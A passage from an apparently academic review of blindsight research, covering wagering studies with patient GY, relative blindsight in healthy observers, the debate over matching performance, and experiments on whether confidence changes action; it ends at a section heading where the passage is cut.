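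Studies of larger groups have usually found that accuracy and awareness go together. Phillips cites a 2004 study by Antony Morland and colleagues in which only three patients with hemianopia could discriminate moving stimuli. All three reported awareness, and those who couldn't discriminate the stimuli reported none.

The newest of these studies, *Generalisation of training-induced recovery in occipital stroke* (2026), followed people through six months of visual training. Better performance was already associated with more reported awareness before training, and the study suggests that the classical definition of blindsight may not fit most of its participants. Training increased the number of trials on which they reported awareness. Brogaard describes an earlier study in which three months of practice improved both accuracy and awareness.

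This correlation across people is some evidence for a single signal, but patients with more surviving tissue would probably have both better guesses and more awareness even if the two depended on different pathways. The awareness ratings in the 2026 study also included trials on which the participants were wrong. After the training, participants still reported awareness on less than 50% of trials.

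Patients differ considerably in how often they report awareness. *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing* (2025) divided eight patients with cerebral blindness into four who reported awareness in the blind field on more than 10% of trials and four who reported it less often. All eight reported it at least sometimes. One could "sense there was movement", and another was "confident about color but not shape". Some of the awareness in the less aware group occurred when patients moved their eyes and looked straight at the stimulus, so a report can come from normal vision.

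A single-case study, *Neural patterns of conscious visual awareness in the Riddoch syndrome* (2023), varied the stimuli so that its patient, ST, went from blindness to consciously seeing movement. His accuracy and awareness rose together, with no sign of the dissociation between them that defines blindsight. ST's syndrome involves conscious vision of movement by definition, so his case is a poor test of whether other patients lack it.

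Garric and colleagues reported an apparent opposite of blindsight in 2019. They used a five-point scale based on how patients describe their own blind fields, with "I felt something" a step below "I saw something". According to *The Relation Between Subjective and Objective Measures of Visual Awareness*, a 2024 review, four of the 17 patients tested gave ratings that distinguished targets from blanks, although they could not identify the targets. Three of these four were also at chance when they had to detect the target in a forced choice.

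Derrien and colleagues, who include Garric, call this "blindsense" and report it in a much higher proportion of patients, half of them. They accept that the finding needs confirmation. It is puzzling because rating targets higher than blanks is itself a way of detecting them, and it is unclear why patients' forced choices should not reflect the same information. If blindsense is real, some patients feel that something is there but cannot use that feeling even when an experimenter asks them to.

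### Betting on an answer

Asking people to bet avoids the words "see" and "aware" and gives them a reason to use whatever they know. After each answer, the person stakes a small or a large sum on being right. Someone who can tell which answers are likely to be right will stake more on those. In 2007 Persaud, McLeod and Cowey proposed this as an objective measure of awareness. In a yes-no task GY was right on 70% of trials but wagered optimally on only 48%, about the rate expected from random betting.

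One of Phillips's objections concerns the payoffs. Suppose people can stake £1 or £2 on each answer, winning the stake if they are right and losing it if they are wrong. Someone who is right 70% of the time makes an average of 40p per trial by always staking £1 and 80p by always staking £2. They can choose the larger stake without knowing which answers are right, or even that they are above chance, because at chance it costs them nothing on average. Betting high every time was also the best strategy in the 2007 experiment, so perfect betting would not have shown that GY was aware of anything.

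GY's poor betting doesn't show that he was unaware either. Most people dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain. Someone who minds losses twice as much should choose the larger stake only if they are more than two-thirds sure of being right. If a faint but conscious impression made them 60% sure, they would bet low. Aaron Schurger and Shlomi Sher raised the possibility of loss aversion in 2008. It would fit the degraded-conscious-vision view well, since GY would be as reluctant to bet high as he was to say "yes".

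The score also depended on both GY's general willingness to bet and how closely his bets tracked his accuracy, so a cautious bettor would look like one who didn't know which of his answers were right.

### Bets in both fields

In 2011, Persaud and colleagues compared GY's sighted and blind fields, weakening the stimuli in the sighted field until he could discriminate them only as well as those in the blind field. According to Michel and Lau, GY reported awareness on 43% of trials in the sighted field and 3% in the blind field. But he bet high about equally often in both, and his bets followed his accuracy less closely in the blind field.

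If the signals were equally strong and equally noisy in both fields, GY's cut-off for reporting awareness would have to be about 1.7 standard deviations higher in the blind field to explain the large difference in awareness. Michel and Lau doubt that he could have chosen such different criteria, because healthy people find it hard to keep separate criteria for different places. They admit, though, that stimuli he discriminated equally well may not have been equally easy to detect. If the blind-field stimuli were harder to detect, the cut-offs need not have differed so much.

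Someone can bet high equally often in both fields and still know less about one of them. In an invented example, a person answers 100 questions in each field and bets high on 60 of them.

| | Sighted field | Blind field |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 75 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| Correct when betting high | 52 of 60 (87%) | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Correct when betting low | 23 of 40 (58%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |

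Performance and average confidence are the same in the two columns, but a high bet predicts a correct answer well in the sighted field and only slightly in the blind field.

Michel and Lau answer the objections to wagering by pointing out that GY bet high equally often in his blind and sighted fields. If he bet badly in the blind field because he was afraid of losing, he should have bet high less often there. General caution or a poor overall strategy should have affected both fields. They also argue that the later, bias-free measures were meant mainly to remove differences in willingness to bet, and GY showed no such difference.

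This answers the objection about loss aversion well, but it is less complete on the question of strategy. Phillips notes that in the 2011 experiment, too, GY could do best without any insight by always betting on his own answers. He may have come closer to doing this in the blind field, where he knew from long experience that his guesses were good, while betting in the sighted field according to how each trial felt. His total number of high bets could still have been about the same.

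GY's knowledge of his own case could also have affected his reports. He knows that researchers describe him as performing well without awareness, and a person trying to fit that description would deny awareness and bet confidently. This would answer Michel and Lau's question of why his expectations would have lowered his reports of awareness but not his bets. It can't fully explain his reports, though, because his awareness also changed within the blind field when experimenters altered a stimulus's contrast or speed, or only moved it to another place, and these changes did not match the changes in his performance.

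GY's bets still tracked his accuracy to some extent. Brian Maniscalco and Lau noted in 2012 that his metacognitive sensitivity in the blind field appeared above chance, although worse than in the sighted field. Morten Overgaard has suggested that this is evidence of weak conscious vision, and it does fit a single signal better than a signal completely cut off from judgement. But Maniscalco and Lau took it as a sign that awareness and insight into one's answers are separable.

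They found that healthy people also lack perfect insight and proposed several reasons why. Information may decay after the answer, more noise may build up before the confidence judgement, or the cut-off for feeling confident may vary more than the one for choosing. Any of these could happen to a conscious signal. Anil Seth had argued in 2008 that bets measure what people know about their own performance, not perceptual consciousness as such. The 2011 results support him, because GY bet high about equally often in both fields while his reports of awareness differed fourteenfold.

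### What GY's bets imply about low confidence

GY was about as willing to bet money on his blind-field answers as on equally good answers in the sighted field, but he had much less idea which of his blind-field answers were right. If low confidence had kept him from using his blind field, he should have been less willing to bet on it, so general distrust of that field can't explain his results in this experiment. Ko and Lau's model, in which the brain judges damaged vision by a standard from before the injury, predicts low confidence in the blind field, and to that extent GY's bets count against it.

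Poor insight of this kind could still discourage action. If the person in the invented example acted whenever they would bet high, they would act 60 times in each field but make 14 mistakes in the blind field and 8 in the sighted one. A person who kept finding that their strong hunches were no more accurate than their weak ones might reasonably stop acting on hunches.

GY's bets also came after an experimenter had made him answer. In a discrimination task, a stimulus appears on every trial, so he could be confident in his choice without first deciding whether anything was there, as he would have to at home. In 2007 he bet on whether a target had appeared, which is closer to everyday life, and he did worse. But loss aversion could explain that result, and the two experiments differed in too many ways to compare directly.

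After decades of experiments, GY was also unusually well placed to know that his guesses were good. Newly injured patients lack this experience, so low average confidence could help to explain why they do not act unprompted, even though it does not explain GY's case.

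## Healthy observers who perform equally but report seeing less

GY's two visual fields differ in much more than awareness, because one depends on a damaged visual cortex. He has also had decades to form opinions about both, and hardly anyone else has taken the same tests. Researchers have therefore tried to produce the same pattern, called relative blindsight, in people with healthy brains. They look for two conditions in which people answer equally well but say they see less in one.

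### Why researchers match performance

Patients' remaining vision in the blind field is usually poor as well as unacknowledged. If a patient steps round a chair on the sighted side but bumps into one on the blind side, the cause may be a lack of awareness or a lack of good information about the chair. Comparing the two sides can't show which, because the blind side lacks both.

Many experiments on awareness in healthy people have the same problem, including some that seem to avoid it by showing one faint target hundreds of times. Researchers compare the trials on which people saw the target with those on which they didn't, but the internal response to the target varies from trial to trial. If responses to the target average 2 standard deviations above those to blanks, and a person says "seen" whenever the response is above that average, the responses average 2.8 on "seen" trials and 1.2 on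 "unseen" ones. Any difference in brain activity or behaviour could come from the stronger signal rather than from awareness.

The comparison also depends on the person's criterion. If this person becomes stricter and says "seen" only above 3, the average signal rises to 3.5 on "seen" trials and 1.7 on "unseen" trials, which then include many fairly strong signals. *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness* presents simulations and recordings of brain waves as evidence that such shifts distort measures of both conscious and unconscious processing.

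In matching, the experimenter finds two kinds of display that people identify equally accurately, then compares how often people report seeing each. This avoids sorting trials by what people say.

### Square or diamond, seen or guessed

Lau and Passingham (2006), in *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness*, found such a pair with metacontrast masking, in which a later shape hides an earlier one. A white square or diamond appeared briefly on a black screen. A larger white shape then appeared around it, with a hole that either a square or a diamond would fit into. People said whether the first shape had been a square or a diamond, and then whether they had seen it or just guessed.

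This kind of mask reduces accuracy only a little if it appears at the same moment as the target or long afterwards, and most at intervals in between, so a short interval and a longer one can give the same accuracy. Lau and Passingham chose 33 and 100 milliseconds. People told squares from diamonds about equally well at both, but at 33 milliseconds they more often said they had guessed.

The researchers also scanned people's brains during the task. *Brain correlates of visual consciousness* (Bownds, 2006) reproduces the main results. Only the middle of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, towards the top and side of the front of the brain, was more active at the longer interval. Activity in the parietal cortex did not differ significantly, even at a looser statistical threshold. When the researchers compared correct answers with errors across both intervals, they found differences in prefrontal,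 premotor, parietal and temporal areas. They suggested that earlier studies had linked parietal activity to consciousness partly because people in those studies performed better when they were aware.

That illustrates well what matching can do, but the prefrontal difference has more than one possible explanation. Someone who has seen a shape may hold it in mind while waiting to answer, and *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception from neural correlates of reporting one's perception* warns that comparisons between aware and unaware trials pick up such later processing. Matching accuracy doesn't remove this processing from the comparison. In *Minority reports*, Michel and Morales defend the prefrontal cortex's role in consciousness against the view that its activity reflects only the report.

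Matched comparisons have also implicated other areas. When researchers scanned GY with performance matched across his blind and sighted fields, stimuli in the sighted field produced more activity in both parietal and prefrontal areas. Another group hid images shown to one eye by flashing patterns to the other, and found that activity in high-level visual areas varied with reported visibility even when people located the images equally well.

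### Two appearances of the same target

Jannati and Di Lollo (2012), in *Relative blindsight arises from a criterion confound in metacontrast masking*, argued that people in Lau and Passingham's experiment were judging different things at the two intervals. The visual system tends to fuse images that arrive within about 40 milliseconds of each other, so at 33 milliseconds the target and mask would look like one white shape. Neither a square nor a diamond completely fills the hole in the mask, so four small black triangles are left over, and their positions show which target it was. At 100 milliseconds, people see the target and mask as separate events and can see the target's outline.

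Someone who infers from four triangles that the target was a square might reasonably say they guessed. In Kahneman's terms, the criterion content differs between the intervals. Their situation closely resembles that of Phillips's colour-blind driver at a stop light.

Jannati and Di Lollo first repeated Lau and Passingham's experiment with 30 students, who did 84 trials at each of eight intervals. Accuracy was about the same at 35 and 105 milliseconds, but the students reported seeing the target significantly less often at 35. The average drop was a little over half the standard deviation of the students' individual drops. Jannati and Di Lollo had therefore reproduced the effect, though they did not accept Lau and Passingham's explanation of it.

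They then changed the display so that the fused image would give no extra clue. The target was two columns of three dots with one dot missing, and the mask was more columns of dots on either side. 22 new students said whether the gap was on the left or the right. Accuracy matched at 28 and 250 milliseconds, and at 56 and 112. Reports of seeing were about equal within each pair, so there was no relative blindsight.

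This null result supports their explanation, but a study of 22 people would miss an effect as large as the one in their first experiment about three times in ten. Reports of seeing also fell behind accuracy at the shortest intervals in the new task. Jannati and Di Lollo thought the crowded display might have made people less confident.

A third experiment changed one phrase in the instructions. The previous group had been told to press a button if they "actually" saw the target, and the eleven students in this group were told to press it if they "think that" they saw it. Reports of seeing rose sharply, but accuracy stayed the same. The reports also stopped varying significantly with the interval, so matched intervals could not be compared.

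### The search for a bias-free version

Balsdon and Azzopardi published a broader critique in 2015. They repeated the square-or-diamond task at four levels of difficulty and asked for confidence ratings from 1 to 4. They found relative blindsight at the two easiest levels when they counted ratings of 3 and 4 as "seen", but not when they counted every rating above 1. It also disappeared when they measured performance with a strict forced choice, in which both shapes appear on every trial and the person says how they were arranged. They also found no difference when they used bias-free measures of both performance and awareness. They concluded that relative blindsight in healthy people was just variation in response bias.

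In their 2016 reply, Peters, Ro and Lau accepted that judging whether a single shape is a "square" or a "diamond" is not a strict forced choice, and that a preference for one answer could lower accuracy. But they argued that because both shapes are equally bright, people have little reason to prefer either, and even less to prefer it in only one of the two intervals.

Such a preference would also have to be very strong to lower accuracy much. A person with a d′ of 1.2 between squares and diamonds and no preference is right 73% of the time. If they favour "square" enough to say it on two-thirds of trials, they are still right 70% of the time. In later experiments Maniscalco and Lau measured performance as d′, which removes the effect of such a preference, and still found relative blindsight.

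Peters, Ro and Lau found the effect of regrouping the confidence ratings unsurprising, and compared it to counting overweight people in the United States and Hong Kong. A cut-off of 200 pounds would show a difference between the two populations. At 50 pounds everyone would count as overweight, and at 600 almost nobody would, so the difference would vanish although nobody's weight had changed. The same happens with reports of seeing. If the evidence behind them is on average 0.4 standard deviations stronger in one condition, a cut-off halfway between the two averages gives 58% "seen" responses in the stronger condition and 42% in the weaker one. Lowering the cut-off by 2 standard deviations raises these figures to 99% and 96%.

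They objected mainly to using bias-free measures of awareness, which are designed to be unaffected by how high a person's ratings are overall. Relative blindsight is a difference in that overall level, so these measures will remove it whether it comes from what people see or from how they choose to answer.

The two intervals came up in random order within one session, so general caution can't explain the difference between them, just as it can't explain the difference between GY's two fields. But people could easily apply a stricter criterion to a fused shape with triangles than to a clear outline, even without knowing the interval, and that could explain the difference. Jannati and Di Lollo's objection is therefore harder to answer than Balsdon and Azzopardi's.

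Peters, Ro and Lau say that the later experiments also used displays in which the criterion content was better matched. *The signal processing architecture underlying subjective reports of sensory awareness* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2016) reports one of these experiments and compares several mathematical models of how an answer and a visibility report might arise. Hierarchical models fit the data best. In these models, the visibility report comes from a later stage that draws on the stage responsible for the answer, so an injury or a mask could affect the later stage more than the earlier one. This differs from having two separate signals, one conscious and one not. However, a good fit to healthy people's data doesn't show that a brain without V1 works the same way.

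Lau's laboratory has stopped using the metacontrast method. The effect replicated but was small, and Lau acknowledged that the original study had not monitored the timing of the displays carefully. At most, the effect shows that reports of seeing can differ somewhat when accuracy is equal, whereas GY's reports differed far more between his two visual fields.

Relative blindsight may also occur when people have to recall what they saw. In the attentional blink, people watch a rapid stream of items and often miss a second target that comes soon after the first. *Modelling the simultaneous encoding/serial experience theory of the perceptual moment* reports that free recall and visibility ratings changed differently as the time between targets varied. To produce this result through a shift in criterion, people would have to shift it only when the targets were close together. Free recall offers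 no list of alternatives, so this result depends less on forced guessing than most, although the experimenter still asks for the answer.

### Hidden textures

Other researchers wanted to completely remove healthy people's awareness without making their guesses less accurate. Kolb and Braun claimed to have done this in 1995 with two displays that stayed on the screen for up to a second, far longer than the usual masked flash.

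Kolb and Braun reported that people reliably located a patch in two kinds of display without consciously experiencing it, and that neither participants' descriptions nor a more objective measure showed any awareness. In one display, each eye saw a field of short lines with a patch where the lines ran at right angles to the rest. Wherever one eye saw lines tilted left, the other saw lines tilted right, so with both eyes open nothing distinguished the patch from its surroundings. The other display hid a patch in a similar way, using textures that moved in opposite directions.

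Morgan, Mason and Solomon published a failed replication of the finding in 1997, and Robichaud and Stelmach published another in 2003. Peters, Ro and Lau, who would benefit from being able to study blindsight in healthy people, list it among the results that others could not reproduce. If the finding were reliable, it would be closer to patients' blindsight than anything obtained with masks, because participants had plenty of time to look.

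### Magnetic pulses

In 2005 Boyer, Harrison and Ro used magnetic pulses from a coil at the back of the head (transcranial magnetic stimulation) to stop people from seeing a target. On trials where people said they were unaware of the target, they could still judge its orientation or colour better than chance. In other experiments people moved their eyes to targets they said they hadn't seen, or corrected the path of a reaching hand in response to them.

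In *Brain-Stimulation Induced Blindsight*, David Lloyd and two colleagues tested whether a strict criterion could produce the same results. They added blank trials to calculate d′ for detection, and gave some pulses to the top of the head, where a pulse feels and sounds similar but should not affect vision. The target was a faint bar tilted to the left or right, and the pulse came a tenth of a second after it. People said whether they had seen the bar and then judged its tilt.

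Ten people took part in each experiment, including the three researchers in the first. In the first experiment, participants reported whether they had seen anything at all, and in the second, whether they had seen the tilt.

| | Pulse to visual cortex | Pulse to top of head |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: average d′ | 0.71 | 1.47 |
| First experiment: correct tilt on "unseen" targets | 57% | 58% |
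| Second experiment: average d′ | 1.32 | 2.39 |
| Second experiment: correct tilt on "unseen" targets | 63% | 75% |

The pulse to the visual cortex roughly halved sensitivity, but people judged "unseen" targets no better after it than after the pulse to the top of the head, which left their vision intact. In the second experiment, they judged the tilt of "unseen" bars correctly 63% of the time after the visual-cortex pulse and 75% of the time after the other. People with undisturbed vision therefore also call many faint bars unseen when they have enough information to judge the tilt. Without this comparison, a researcher might have called the 63% blindsight.

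Lloyd's group also expected a real loss of awareness to lower sensitivity more for detecting the bar than for judging its tilt, but this did not happen in either experiment. In a third experiment, people showed how they would grasp the bar instead of pressing a key, in case an unconscious visual pathway controlled their hand movements better than their key presses. There was no genuine dissociation in that experiment either.

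Peters, Ro and Lau objected that the bars may have been too faint to activate the routes that bypass V1. They added that the coil and pulses may have been too weak to produce a proper blind patch, whereas Boyer's group had used a larger, circular coil and pulses 10% stronger than those needed to suppress vision. They also pointed out that the √2 rule applies only to strict forced choices, so nobody knows in advance how sensitivity to a bar's presence should compare with sensitivity to its tilt.

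The last objection is correct but only a limited problem, because the pulses to the top of the head give a direct comparison. Whatever the normal relation between the two tasks is, a pulse that removed only awareness should have changed it. The objections about strength are more serious. Halving sensitivity to a bar that people could barely see is very different from what happens when a patient who has lost V1 looks at a bright spot. Lloyd's results show that response bias can produce apparent blindsight in these experiments, but not that it produced Boyer's results, where the targets were easier to see and the pulses more disruptive.

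### More evidence for both answers

Experimenters can also make people more confident without making them more accurate, and without using visual masks or magnetic stimulation. Koizumi, Samaha, Maniscalco and their colleagues have used versions of this method. A person sees left-tilted and right-tilted stripes superimposed in visual noise and says which are stronger. The experimenter then increases the contrast of both sets. This adds evidence for both the right and the wrong answer, so confidence can rise while accuracy stays the same.

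This happens if people choose by comparing the two sets of stripes but judge their confidence mainly by the strength of the winner. Suppose the responses to the stronger and weaker stripes average 1.5 and 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The person is right 76% of the time. If they feel confident whenever the larger response is above 2.5, they feel confident on 18% of trials. Now raise both averages by 1.5, to 3 and 2. The person is still right 76% of the time, because the difference hasn't changed, but feels confident on 79% of trials. (Real responses usually get noisier as they get stronger, so experimenters must adjust the two contrasts until accuracy matches.)

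An injury that weakened the responses to both alternatives could have the opposite effect. The responses to an X and an O might still differ enough for a patient to choose correctly, while neither was strong enough to make them confident. That would explain low confidence without assuming the patient is especially cautious, but it does not fit GY's bets in 2011.

The method separates confidence from accuracy more cleanly than metacontrast does, because people do the same task in the same way in both conditions. But the high-contrast stripes are easier to see as stripes, so people who say they look clearer are right, and nobody would say the low-contrast stripes are seen unconsciously. The method is therefore best suited to finding out what confidence does when accuracy is held constant, and is less useful for studying vision without any awareness.

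### Comparing two intervals

In 2015 Peters and Lau tried to find completely unconscious discrimination in healthy people with a method that avoids the word "seen". Michel explains in *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception* why a "not seen" answer is hard to interpret. One person may give it when they vaguely feel that something appeared, and another only when they feel that nothing did. People may also use one criterion for all the stimuli in an experiment that mixes strong and weak ones. A criterion that suits stimuli of middling strength will be too strict for the weak ones.

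Each trial in Peters and Lau's experiment had two intervals. In each interval, people judged whether a masked patch of stripes tilted left or right. They then bet on whichever judgement they were more confident about. They did not know that one interval sometimes contained no stripes. If they perceived the stripes entirely unconsciously, an interval with stripes should have felt the same as a blank one. They would judge the tilt better than chance but still bet at random between the two intervals.

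Nobody showed this pattern. When people could judge the tilt at all, they also tended to bet on the interval with the stripes. The result was the same when they judged which interval had the more visible stripes. *Normal observers show no evidence for blindsight in facial emotion perception* reports a similar result for facial expressions.

This result is compatible with that of the 2006 study, which Lau also co-wrote. Relative blindsight requires only a difference in reported awareness between two conditions, while Peters and Lau were looking for absolute blindsight, in which awareness is missing altogether.

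Michel disputes the conclusion that healthy people have no unconscious perception, because they may have been conscious of something other than the tilt. To judge the tilt, a person must represent it, but to bet on the right interval, they only have to notice that something was there. They might consciously see a greyish blob in one interval and nothing in the other, bet on the blob, and judge its tilt from information they were not conscious of. This is plausible because masks can hide an object's outline while leaving its brightness visible. The stroke patient SL described much the same experience. Michel uses the term "criterion content fallacy" for the mistake of treating awareness of something as awareness of the feature that the person used.

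Michel concludes that researchers who use such tests may routinely underestimate unconscious perception. That is a fair point about the method, but it isn't positive evidence that the tilt was unconscious, since people who dimly saw the tilt would have placed the same bets. A better version of the experiment might put a patch with no tilt in the other interval, equal in size and brightness, so that people could tell the intervals apart only by the stripes. If they judged the tilt well and still bet at random, Michel's explanation would have direct support.

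Michel also warns against giving too much weight to later studies that repeated the method. In one, which used magnetic pulses, only about 5% of the trials were relevant to whether unconscious perception occurred. He considers GY's 1997 results, in which forced choice was more sensitive than yes-no detection, perhaps the most successful demonstration of unconscious perception so far. His criticism of Peters and Lau doesn't apply to those results, because GY did badly at saying whether something was there, the part of the task where vague awareness of a blob would have helped.

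### Whether matching removes too much

The case for matching assumes that good performance and consciousness are separate things. Michel (2026), in *Consciousness doesn't do that*, argues that signal strength is a confound in research on what consciousness is for. He defines signal strength as how well a person can discriminate a feature, however bright or loud the stimulus is. If people can learn or plan with conscious stimuli but not with unconscious ones, the unconscious signals may have been too weak to be useful. In a 2022 book, Lau made a similar argument about what he calls performance capacity.

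Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, objected on 23 January that signal strength might be part of consciousness. Michel and Lau had already considered the extreme version of this idea. On that version, comparing only cases with equal signal strength would be like testing whether tall people do better at basketball by comparing only people with equally long bones, which is absurd because longer bones make people taller. They replied that consciousness is different, since blindsight shows that a strong signal can occur without it.

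Schwitzgebel pointed out that height can also change while bone length stays the same. People are a centimetre or two taller in the morning than at night, because the tissue between their bones compresses during the day. A researcher could hold bone length constant and measure whether people play better basketball in the morning, but this would be a poor way to study height, because it would leave out nearly all of the variation that matters and add time of day as a confound. So even if two things can vary separately, it doesn't follow that researchers should hold one constant when studying the other.

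Matching performance can hide a benefit of consciousness. Suppose that being conscious of a stimulus raises a person's d′ for it from 1.5 to 2. To match performance, the experimenter has to dim the stimulus in the conscious condition until d′ is back to 1.5. If the person then plans no better than in the unconscious condition, the experimenter may conclude that consciousness doesn't help with planning. But it might help by raising d′, and dimming the stimulus cancelled that increase.

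Schwitzgebel connects this to global workspace theory, according to which information is conscious when it is broadly available for report, memory, planning and other uses. If discriminating a stimulus is one of those uses, holding discrimination constant also holds constant part of what the theory counts as consciousness. He concludes that researchers can't use matched experiments to argue against the theory without assuming it is false.

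Michel replied beneath the post that nobody would study the function of conscious vision by asking people to close their eyes on half the trials. They would fail every visual task on those trials, and the experiment would show only that people need some vision to use vision. He thinks many standard masks do nearly the same, because they degrade the signal so early that no useful unconscious vision is left to test. Schwitzgebel agreed with almost all of this. They disagree about how far to extend performance matching beyond the obvious cases, and Michel thinks anyone who accepts it there should give a principled reason for rejecting it elsewhere.

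Michel also argued that some differences, such as how people bet, remain after performance is matched, which would be odd if matching removed what researchers were trying to study. He thought global workspace theorists could not claim that all discrimination depends on the workspace, because unconscious discrimination would then be impossible. They could claim instead that the workspace improves discrimination. He conceded that requiring exactly matched performance might then be too strict, but differences that arise before the workspace would still be a confound.

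Lau stressed how widely consciousness and discrimination separate in blindsight. Patients who deny seeing anything can be right 80 or 90% of the time, which is a far larger effect than a centimetre of height. Schwitzgebel answered that these patients might be like rare people who have no bones and stand with the help of plastic frames. Such people would show that height without bones is possible, but bones would still make everyone else tall. Likewise, people with blindsight might discriminate by an unusual route, while consciousness and discrimination remain closely connected in most people.

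This limits what experiments on healthy people can show about patients, and what experiments on patients can show about healthy people. Evidence that the two dissociate after brain damage doesn't settle how they are related in an undamaged brain, and Lau's small effect in healthy people isn't enough to settle it alone. Michel finds it ad hoc to set blindsight aside as an exception, because exceptions often allow scientists to choose between causal theories.

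Schwitzgebel's example of education shows that the right comparison depends on the question. Education affects income partly by affecting occupation. Comparing only people with the same occupation therefore underestimates education's total effect on income, but correctly measures its effect apart from occupation. Comparing a patient's blind field with a sighted field weakened to the same accuracy likewise leaves out any effect consciousness has through discrimination. If the patient acts unprompted only in the sighted field, poor discrimination can't explain the failure to act in the blind field. If the patient acts unprompted in neither, consciousness might still promote action in ordinary life by making things easier to discriminate.

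## Whether confidence alone changes what people do

If patients with blindsight rarely act unprompted because they don't trust their blind-field vision, then anyone who becomes less confident in what they see should use it less, even if their accuracy stays the same. Metacognitive trust is this readiness to rely on a signal because one treats it as reliable. Several researchers have tested this prediction in healthy people, using displays that change confidence but not accuracy. Their results depend on what counts as "using" information.

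Suppose someone gets a faint impression of a chair on their left. If a friend asks where the chair is, low confidence might make the answer less accurate, or it might leave accuracy unchanged but make the person want another look before answering. If nobody asks, the person might never do anything about the chair. Patients' everyday inaction is a failure to start acting, so experiments on how well or how readily people answer are only indirect evidence about it.

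### Pressing a key or holding back

Koizumi, Maniscalco and Lau (2015), in *Does perceptual confidence facilitate cognitive control?*, showed 24 students overlapping left-tilted and right-tilted stripes. Increasing the contrast of both sets raised average confidence from 2.17 to 2.42 on a four-point scale, with no overall change in d′. The students then had to press a key as fast as they could if the stronger stripes tilted one way, and not press if they tilted the other way.

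People were no better at telling the two signals apart when the contrast was high, though they should have been if confidence helped them use what they saw. They didn't press significantly faster either. But their criterion for pressing was significantly lower, so they were more inclined to press whichever signal appeared. Koizumi and colleagues suggest that confidence may encourage action in general, and they connect this with the low confidence and few voluntary responses of patients with blindsight.

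This result comes closest to the evidence the trust account requires, but the students' general lean towards pressing looks more like a reaction to a stronger display than like trust in their vision. Someone who is more confident that the stripes mean "don't press" has a better reason not to press. The students also rated their confidence in separate blocks, so we don't know how confident they felt when they pressed.

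A second experiment, with 19 students and moving dots, was inconclusive. More dots made people more confident but also more accurate, so the researchers excluded the five students whose accuracy had changed most. Among the other 14, confidence differed only slightly (2.44 and 2.40), and neither d′ nor the criterion for pressing differed significantly. The criterion did shift when all 19 were included, but their better accuracy could explain that.

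In two further experiments, with 19 and 22 students, the stripes or dots were a cue to whether people would next have to judge if a letter was a vowel or if a number was odd. Higher confidence in the cue didn't make them faster overall. After the high-contrast stripes, they were faster if the letter or number came 0.4 seconds later, but slower if it came 0.8 seconds later. The dots produced no such pattern.

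These two experiments are weak evidence that confidence makes no difference. The letter or number itself showed which task to do, so people could ignore the cue. Making the cue harder to read didn't significantly slow them down either. If accuracy had no measurable effect on speed, it isn't surprising that confidence had none.

### Keeping a tilt in mind

*Dissociating Perceptual Confidence from Discrimination Accuracy Reveals No Influence of Metacognitive Awareness* (Samaha, Barrett and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people remember a stimulus better when they are more confident about what they saw. Fifteen people judged the tilt of stripes in visual noise. Halving the contrast of both the stripes and the noise made participants less confident without measurably changing their sensitivity (d′).

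The same people then had to remember the tilt of one or three patches for seven seconds. A clearly visible patch then appeared, and they said whether its tilt matched that of the patch they had seen in the same place. With one patch to remember, d′ was 1.32 at high contrast and 1.33 at low contrast. A Bayesian analysis favoured no effect by ten to one over a benefit modelled on one of Koizumi's experiments. With three patches it favoured no effect by only two to one, so a small benefit is still possible.

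However, the difference in confidence may not have carried over to the memory task. Ratings averaged 2.67 at high contrast and 2.62 at low contrast for one patch, and 2.37 and 2.35 for three, but neither difference was reliable. Seven seconds is also long enough to decide "left" and remember the word, and Samaha and colleagues acknowledge that people may have remembered their first decision or guess.

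Even if confidence has no effect on such tasks, the trust account could still be correct, because participants had to answer on every trial. Patients with blindsight guess well when pressed to answer, however unsure they say they are. The account was meant to explain only what happens when they aren't prompted.

### Paying for another look

Confidence has a clearer effect on whether people commit to an answer. Desender, Boldt and Yeung (2018), in *Subjective Confidence Predicts Information Seeking in Decision Making*, compared weak evidence with variable evidence. In this kind of task, people see eight coloured shapes and judge whether the average colour is more red or more blue. When the evidence is weak, the shapes are all similar purples close to the boundary between red and blue. When it is variable, they are a wide mix of colours whose average is further from the boundary. If experimenters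 adjust the colours so that people are equally accurate with both, people are less confident about the mix.

In one experiment, 20 people did a task under two conditions and could ask for more information before they answered. Their accuracy was the same in both conditions, but they asked more often in the one that made them less confident. A preregistered replication with 50 people and harder versions of the task gave the same result.

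People might look again at a varied display for some other reason, such as having more to inspect. They should also care how much a second look will help, which can differ between two displays that are equally hard at first. In a follow-up, *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making*, Desender, Murphy and colleagues (2019) gave people 5 points for a correct final answer and deducted 5 for an error and 1 for seeing an easier version of the display. A correct answer was therefore worth 10 points more than an error. A second look was worthwhile only if it raised the chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points, which is impossible for someone who is already 95% sure.

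The researchers found a pattern in each person's brain activity that distinguished their confident decisions from their unconfident ones. Just after the first answer on a trial, the same pattern predicted better than chance whether the person would ask for another look. But the attempt to separate confidence from accuracy failed this time, because the 15 people analysed were about equally confident in the two conditions and performed slightly differently. The follow-up therefore strengthens the evidence linking confidence to second looks but doesn't show that confidence matters apart from accuracy.

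In the 2018 experiments, less confident people did more. If patients simply distrusted an impression on their blind side, we might expect them to keep turning to check it with their sighted field, which takes almost no effort. Counting these glances would be a useful test. A patient who feels sure that nothing is there would have no reason to glance, but being confidently wrong is a different problem from low confidence.

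Low confidence doesn't always go with more searching. In *Confidence Updating of Visual Information Gathering in Difficult and Costly Situations*, a 2026 conference abstract, people paid for each card they turned over before judging which colour was more common. When cards cost more, they turned over fewer and were less confident, presumably because they had seen less. Accuracy wasn't matched in that experiment. Because behaviour can affect confidence as well as the other way round, experimenters need to change confidence directly to test its effect.

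How well people's confidence matches their accuracy may matter as much as how confident they are. Balsdon, Wyart and Mamassian (2020), in *Confidence controls perceptual evidence accumulation*, showed people a series of images that each added some evidence. Those who were better at choosing when to stop and decide also made more accurate confidence judgements. GY's bets followed his accuracy less closely in his blind field, so he might also be poor at judging when he had enough evidence there to act. This extrapolates from differences between healthy people.

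### Avoiding tasks that feel uncertain

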